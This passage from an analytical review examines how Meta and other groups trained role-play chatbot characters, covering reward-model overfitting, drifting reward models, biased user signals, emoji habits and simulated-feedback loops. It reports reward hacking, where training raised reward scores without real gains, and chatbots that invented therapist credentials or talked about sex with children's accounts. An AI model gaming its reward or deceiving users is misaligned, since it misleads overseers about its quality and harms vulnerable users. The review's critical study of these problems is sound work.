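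They conclude that training for engagement need not conflict with training characters to follow instructions. The results are consistent with this, but the models were trained for both, because annotators marked and rewrote replies that contradicted the character's description. A company that collects only engagement labels has no reason to expect the same improvement.

The paper's summary also reports that instruction following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. These scores come from IFEval, a general test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. It doesn't test how well a model plays a character. The ordinary Llama model of the same size scored 87.5%, so Meta's model had nearly caught up with it.

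The gap was wider in mathematics. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for ordinary Llama. By version 14 the score had recovered to 58.7%. Over the same versions, the score on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 66.6% to 55.8%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary Llama. Berit doesn't need to write code, but this loss would matter for a character who teaches programming.

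False refusals also became less common, though the paper gives two sets of figures. The main text reports a fall from over 20% to under 5% of replies in users' conversations, while the appendix reports 48.8% for version 9 and 20.4% for version 15. Both sets show the rate more than halving, but the paper leaves the final rate unclear.

### Version 12

In November 2024, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the old version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, the highest figure for any version. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%, so version 12 looked worse there. In the live test, breadth stayed the same and depth fell by 2.9%.

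Nie and colleagues call this reward overfitting, meaning that training raises the reward model's score while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. A reward model learns from a limited set of replies. During reinforcement learning, the chat model produces replies unlike any in that set, and the reward model gives some bad ones high scores. Training reinforces these along with the good replies, so both become more common.

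Meta's second reward model, which wasn't used to guide the reinforcement learning, didn't detect the problem and scored version 12 higher in 66.8% of comparisons on users' conversations. In the appendix, 16.7% of version 12's replies contain an emoji, compared with 20.2% for the successful version 10, although Nie and colleagues also say that version 12 used too many emojis.

Because of this episode, Meta adopted a rule of thumb that a new version's win rate according to the reward model should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The paper reports that versions 13 to 15 followed the rule and did well. But version 14's win rate on users' conversations was 68.1%, and it had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11, with 66.5%, had the second-largest gain in depth. If Meta had applied the rule to all eight versions, it would have stopped the one failure and two of the three biggest successes.

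It could also keep a company from making real progress. Among the seven versions other than version 12, those with higher win rates on users' conversations also tended to gain more in breadth (a correlation of 0.85). Seven versions are too few to rely on, but their results don't suggest that 60% is the best place to stop.

The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. It also makes sense as a warning, because a version that had really improved should do better in both kinds of conversation. But one failure can't show that the gap is a reliable warning. If a company tracks 12 unrelated measures over eight versions, the chance that at least one is highest in the failed version by luck is about 80% (1 − (7/8)¹²).

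The margin of error on version 12's loss of depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%, so the true loss may have been negligible. Version 12 still clearly shows that a win rate of 70.7% can bring no gain. The cause of its failure is also uncertain. The paper cites that failure as one reason for not using predicted user signals as a reward in reinforcement learning. If version 12's training used them, dropping them may have helped later versions more than limiting win rates did.

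A simulation gives better evidence that the problem is general. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put a small language model through four rounds of a similar cycle. A much larger reward model stood in for people, and its score was treated as the true one, so the researchers could compare it with the score used in training. In the first round, the true score eventually collapsed when training pushed the language model too far from its starting point. In later rounds, the reward models used in training matched the true preferences more closely, and the collapse did not recur in the more robust setups. Some overfitting remained after four rounds, and the gains levelled off after about three.

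The best results came from training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and restarting the chat model from the same early version each time. Models that continued from an overfitted version often failed to recover. Meta also pools its preference data and appears to start each version from Llama 3.1, which may help explain why version 13 did well so soon after version 12. The simulation supports stopping early but not the figure of 65%, because Wolf and colleagues measured how far the model had moved from its starting point, not its win rate. Their model also answered general requests and had only 410 million parameters.

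### Reward models that go out of date

Meta needed new preferences in every round because its reward models did little better than guessing on batches they hadn't been trained on. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on all the data up to September 2024 and tested it on pairs of replies that annotators judged later while chatting with characters. It picked the preferred reply 50.3% of the time for the October batch, 50.0% for November and 51.3% for December. Newer reward models reached 54.6% at most on unseen batches. After training on data from a batch, they got 63–67% of that batch right.

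When annotators judged replies to finished conversations, the reward models did somewhat better, scoring 56–62% on new batches and 72–74% after training on them. Nie and colleagues suggest that live chats change more from batch to batch or are harder to judge.

The training cycle is probably another cause. Suppose a reward model has learned that people dislike it when Berit repeats her remark about the fog. Training penalises the habit, so the next version of the chat model rarely repeats the remark. When annotators compare two of that version's replies, neither has the fault, and their choice depends on something the old reward model never learned, such as whether Berit's silence feels hostile. A reward model that was useful in its own round may therefore do little better than chance in the next.

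This also helps explain why large steps are risky. As the chat model changes during reinforcement learning, it produces more replies that the reward model scores less accurately, and no new human labels arrive until the round is over.

Disagreement among annotators makes the problem harder to measure. In a separate experiment, three people judged each pair. Nie and colleagues trained some reward models only on unanimous pairs and others on one randomly chosen person's verdict. Both kinds were right on about 71% of unanimous pairs, up from 67% before this training. When tested on single verdicts, they scored 59–60%, hardly better than the 59% before training.

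One judgement per pair is therefore enough for this kind of training data, but a test set needs several people to judge each pair, or the noise will hide a real improvement. Unanimous pairs are also easier to judge, so 71% overstates how often such a reward model would be right on pairs that are hard to judge.

### Four biases in users' reactions

Annotators' choices supplied the main reward, but Meta also trained models to predict five user signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written comments, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues describe four biases in such signals (the ferry examples are invented):

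- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks what they want and give it to the final answer. The training then favours long answers over questions. A Berit who asks where the passenger is going would get no credit for the good scene that follows.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. Hearts had the same problem in Meta's assistant, where the trained model began to say goodbye too early.
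- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
- A user who has enjoyed the last ten messages may approve of a weak eleventh. The model learns to detect the user's earlier mood, which the new reply can't change.

Because of these biases, Meta used only two of the signals, the thumbs-up and the further message, and only as extra scores when choosing training examples in step 4. A flawed score does limited damage there, because it can only lead to the wrong choice among a handful of existing replies. In reinforcement learning, the model could learn over many rounds to produce whatever replies the flawed score rewards.

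The two signals' predicted scores apparently gave no clear warning of version 12's failure either. In a small study, they had ranked models much as the main reward model did and trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so the signals seemed reliable at first.

### Emojis and other habits

Reinforcement learning can give a chatbot an annoying habit that the reward model doesn't directly reward, although companies usually blame the reward model for such habits. To test whether it was responsible, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps.

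They conclude that the habit came from the training conversations, because the model copies the style of earlier messages, as MiniMax also found in its apps.

Copying surely plays a part, but it doesn't fully explain the increase. The model could already copy emojis before reinforcement learning, so something in the training must have made it do so more. The reward model may have given higher scores to a cheerful tone, and cheerful sentences tend to come with emojis even if the reward model never receives them. Removing the emojis from the earlier messages instead would have tested the copying explanation more directly. If emoji use had still risen, the way the reward model scores wording would be the likelier cause.

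Whatever the cause, Meta now cleans the conversations as well as checking the reward model. In the ferry app, removing stray smileys from Berit's earlier messages before training on them would make sense, because each new version might otherwise use smileys slightly more often.

Meta had more success with faults that a program can count. The characters overused stock phrases, with "OMG" in 4.14% of replies and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Meta used a program to remove such phrases from the training examples and conversations, or make them rarer, which cut their frequency in live use by 60%. Some replies repeated themselves until they reached the maximum length. Meta penalised very long replies and changed how the training treated the marker that ends a reply, and these loops became 57.8% less common.

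Characters also often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. The reward model scored English replies too highly, so Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct it and added Hindi examples to the fine-tuning. The failure rate on a set of difficult cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. But in Meta's regular measurements, version 15 still matched the user's language in only 85.6% of cases for Hindi in its own script. A developer who tested only the cases used to find a fault could easily think it was fixed.

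### Harm that engagement figures miss

Meta set out to raise engagement, so these results don't show whether users were better off. 404 Media found that therapy chatbots on AI Studio, the same product, invented licence numbers and credentials. It also summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation in which some of the chatbots talked about sex with accounts registered as belonging to children. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters. Meta planned to replace the characters with versions that had parental controls and were limited to topics such as sport and education.

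These reports show how a harmful reply can pass the tests described here. A therapist character who invents a licence number is arguably staying in character, so a judge checking whether replies break the character's description might find nothing wrong. The lie may also reassure the user and prolong the conversation, which would count as greater depth. The reports don't establish how often such conversations happened or whether the repeated training made them more common.

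Meta used automatic classifiers to screen characters, users' messages and replies for safety, and a new version had to pass automatic tests and a review by people who tried to provoke bad behaviour. The appendix's results for the fifteen versions include false refusals but not the rate of harmful replies. Outsiders can therefore see that the model refused less over time, but not whether it also answered more requests that it should have refused.

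## Improvement from simulated feedback

A company can also improve its characters without feedback from real users. One model plays the user, another criticises the character's replies, and the developer's software changes the character in response. This loop can produce and check hundreds of long conversations without waiting a week for an A/B test. Nobody at the company has to read what people confide to a companion, and if a change makes Berit flatter the passenger, no real user is exposed to it during this process.

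However, the loop can improve only what its models can detect, and a simulated passenger's approval is weak evidence that a real passenger would approve.

### Editing everything except the model

Li and Wu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue*, describe a loop of this kind at a Chinese company, Henan Chengxi Technology. "Recursive self-improvement" usually refers to AI that builds better AI. Here it means something much narrower, because the model's weights never change. The software edits three things around the model:

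- the character's memory, where each event is stored with the line it came from
- the permanent persona instructions, such as how the character speaks and what motivates it
- the prompt rules, which decide before each reply which memories and what guidance the model receives

A further set of rules, the updater, determines what evidence is enough to call a reply a failure, which of the three parts to edit, and which edits to try first. The loop is recursive because it also revises the updater, based on which earlier edits worked.

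The updater can't change the character's basic facts, the error rubric, the pass marks or its own budget. Without these limits, the easiest way to lower the error count would be to stop counting some errors.

### One failure, from diagnosis to new rule

Li and Wu give the example of an affectionate character who keeps advancing intimacy before the other person has shown any interest. Suppose Berit has a deckhand, Jonas, whose card calls him affectionate, and he takes the hand of the passenger, who has only asked where to put their bag.

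The diagnosis quotes the reply, notes that the two are still strangers, and names the part probably at fault. Naming the part matters because similar failures can have different causes. If a character ignores an earlier quarrel, the software may have failed to store or retrieve it, or the model may have overlooked it in the prompt. In Jonas's case, the memory and persona are fine, so the guidance for the scene is probably at fault.

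The system then proposes several edits, always including the option to change nothing. One edit might change Jonas's permanent instructions to make him less affectionate. Another might add a prompt rule telling him to keep his warm voice but wait for a sign of interest before going further. As MiniMax notes, users differ in the pace they want, so a rule that depends on the passenger's behaviour is safer than a fixed pace.

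To test an edit, the system compares the old and new Jonas in the same scenes, including some in which the passenger has already flirted with him. The edit must reduce the failure by at least a set amount, and Jonas must stay affectionate where affection is welcome. An edit can fail outright if it makes him contradict his basic facts or act for the passenger. The system records both failed and successful edits.

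Suppose these records show that prompt rules usually fixed premature intimacy, while changes to the permanent instructions made characters cold in every scene. If the updater has been changing the permanent instructions for every relationship error, a model can propose a narrower rule that edits the pacing first when the persona is intact and only the timing is wrong. The old and new updaters then repair the same new failures with the same budget, and the new one replaces the old one only if its repairs work better.

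This procedure is sensible, but the example is hypothetical. Li and Wu don't show any edits or rule changes that the system actually made.

### Why errors can fall by 65% with a 49% win rate

The test compared the company's existing system with the improved one. For each system, five models each played the same 50 characters in two 100-round conversations per character, for a total of 500 conversations. A reply counted as bad if it contained at least one error under a rubric adapted from MiniMax's. The share of bad replies fell from 14.00% (6,973 of 49,824) to 4.94% (2,459 of 49,793), a reduction of 65%.

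People also made 600 blind comparisons. The improved system won 294 (49%), tied 187 (31%) and lost 119 (20%).

These results are compatible because most of the old replies had no errors to remove. Suppose raters had compared one random reply from each system, preferred the one without errors, and called everything else a tie:

| Old reply | New reply | Share of pairs | Result for the new system |
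|---|---|---|---|
| No error | No error | 81.8% | Tie |
| Bad | No error | 13.3% | Win |
| No error | Bad | 4.2% | Loss |
| Bad | Bad | 0.7% | Tie |

If the raters had compared single replies and judged them only on errors, the new system would have won only 13% of comparisons, even with the same 65% fall in errors. But they picked a winner 69% of the time, so they either cared about more than errors or read longer passages, which are more likely to contain errors. The paper doesn't report whether they compared single replies or whole conversations. If they read whole conversations, with about 14 bad replies in the old version and 5 in the new one, it is surprising that they still preferred the old version a fifth of the time.

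Excluding ties, the improved system won 71% of comparisons (294 of 413). The margin of error would be about 4 points if the judgements were independent. Some judgements may share a rater, a character or a conversation, but this overlap would have to multiply the variance by about 19 to make an even split plausible, so people probably preferred the improved system.

The fall in errors is also too large to be explained by chance variation among a few characters. Each system wrote about 1,000 replies per character. Even if replies by the same character were fairly similar (ρ = 0.2), the margin of error on the 9-point fall would be about 5 points.

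It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. Models played all the users, and simulated users are often easier to deal with than real ones. The characters and scenes were the company's own. The software edits each character separately, so the 4.94% gain probably applies to characters that had already been through the feedback loop, not to new ones. Li and Wu also pool the results of five unnamed models, so one weak model could account for much of the gain.

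They also didn't test which part of the system caused the improvement. Better memory alone might have removed most of the errors, in which case the recursive part would add little. To find out, they would need to rerun the loop with the updater's rules fixed.

*Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* made a similar comparison with a different loop, which does train weights. One model plays the characters, and another, the rewriter, edits cards and dialogues into scenes that the first model handles badly. On CharacterEval's five-point scale, a small model scored 3.27 after training without the rewriter, 3.37 with a fixed rewriter, and 3.43 with one that kept learning. Adding harder scenes helped more than improving the rewriter. The differences are small, and the scorer, CharacterRM, did poorly in a later comparison with people.

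### When the same judge guides and grades

Any loop of this kind needs a judge to decide which changes to keep. If the same judge also grades the result, changes it kept by mistake will be counted as improvements.

Suppose half of the variation in a judge's scores reflects real quality and the other half reflects its quirks, such as a preference for wistful remarks. Training that favours high-scoring replies will, on average, increase both equally, so when the score rises by 1 point, quality rises by only half a point. The judge's scores will still rise by the full point on new scenes, because it has the same quirks there. Scores from a judge with unrelated quirks would rise by about half a point.

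Li and Wu's procedure excludes the final test scenes from the feedback loop. This guards against fitting the edits to particular scenes, but the edits can still be fitted to a judge. Meta's version 12 showed that a reward model's score can rise substantially without any gain in use.

*PersonaArena* and Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HER*, also used models' judgements to train weights. The four systems differ in who did the grading:

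| System | What guided the changes | What graded the result | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Wu | An unnamed evaluator | An unnamed evaluator with the same error groups | The old and new systems, side by side |
| *PersonaArena* | Three LLM judges and a referee | The same panel, plus two outside tests | The panel's scores |
| *HER* | A reward model built for the purpose | Qwen3-235B, plus Role-Play Bench | The judges' verdicts |
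| *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum* | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o, CharacterRM and Kimi-K2.6 | Nothing in the main paper |

### PersonaArena

PersonaArena builds 1,000 ordinary characters from personal blogs and puts them in everyday scenes, such as a visit to the barber. Three judges score each conversation on eight qualities. When they disagree strongly, each gives its reasons and evidence, and a fourth model decides.

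The researchers used these scores to choose training data for Qwen3-8B, a small model. They fine-tuned it on 1,228 examples from the 50 highest-scoring conversations, which came from various models. They then trained it on 665 preference pairs, drawn from the 50 pairs of conversations with the widest gaps in score. On new characters, the panel's average score rose by 22% after fine-tuning and by 28% after both steps, which put Qwen3-8B ahead of GPT-4.1.

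The results on outside tests were less favorable. On PersonaGym, the trained model's score rose by 12%, from 3.66 to 4.09, but remained below GPT-4.1's 4.28. On RoleBench, the test from *RoleLLM*, the trained model had a win rate of 37.1%, compared with 34.3% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 13 and 12 wins out of 35, so the lead may come from a single comparison. Both tests also used PersonaArena's own characters.

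The improvement is therefore probably real but smaller than the panel's scores suggest. Some of it may also come from imitating stronger models, regardless of which conversations the judges picked. Training on randomly chosen conversations from the same models would show how much the judges' selection added.

The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.683 with those of four annotators. Qwen3-32B alone reached 0.669, so the debates added little overall. No human evaluation compared the small model before and after training, which would have tested the improvement directly.

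### HER

HER separates the model's planning from the character's thoughts, two kinds of thinking that role-play models often mix up. Before Berit speaks, the model might privately plan to have her deflect the question about Nils. Her own thought, "So they talk about him at the inn", is part of the reply the user can read. Du and colleagues used a stronger model to add both kinds of thinking to the book conversations from CoSER, then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the result.

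They then used reinforcement learning. A reward model compared each new reply with one by the fine-tuned version, after first writing criteria for that particular scene. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Other judges graded the finished model:

| Test (out of 100) | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER | 22.86 | 50.92 | 53.12 |
| Role-Play Bench | 50.76 | 58.44 | 65.73 |

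On CoSER, nearly all of the gain came from imitating the stronger model's examples, and reinforcement learning added only 2.2 points. The starting score may also be unusually low, because the starting model seems not to have been trained to follow instructions yet. On Role-Play Bench, reinforcement learning added 7.3 points, and the margins of error don't overlap.

These gains are more credible than PersonaArena's own scores because they come from different judges, but the judges aren't fully independent. The reward model and the CoSER judge both come from the Qwen family, and many of the researchers work at MiniMax, which made Role-Play Bench.

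The average on Role-Play Bench also obscures two declines. The score for not ignoring the user fell from 85.4 to 78.4, and the score for keeping the character engaged fell from 93.1 to 74.4. Nearly all of this happened during fine-tuning. The training conversations come from novels, which have no user, so the model may have learned to play characters well without learning to respond to the user.

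Du and colleagues also found two ways training can go wrong. With unbalanced examples, the reward model learned to rate one reply better on every criterion, without weighing strengths against weaknesses. The role-playing model could also start using the same layout for every reply, such as a thought, an action and then speech. In one run, over 90% of replies shared a single layout within 28 training steps. More varied examples kept this share at around half.

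Humans again checked the judges. The paper reports that the model labelling the training pairs agreed with two experts on 80.5% of 50 held-out pairs. No whole number out of 50 gives 80.5%, but 161 out of 200 does, so the figure may include the 150 pairs that the team had used to refine the labelling instructions. The reward model's accuracy is also uncertain, since it was 93% in one test and 74% in another.

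It is unclear whether all of HER's feedback was simulated. According to its ethics statement, HER used no user data or signals, but an appendix describes feedback collected from users of a live product. A company that chooses simulated feedback to protect privacy would need to resolve this discrepancy before using the released reward model.

Of the four systems, only Li and Wu's has a reported human comparison of its versions before and after improvement. Such a check needn't take long. At the pace of Smith and colleagues' raters, 600 comparisons would take about 15 hours.
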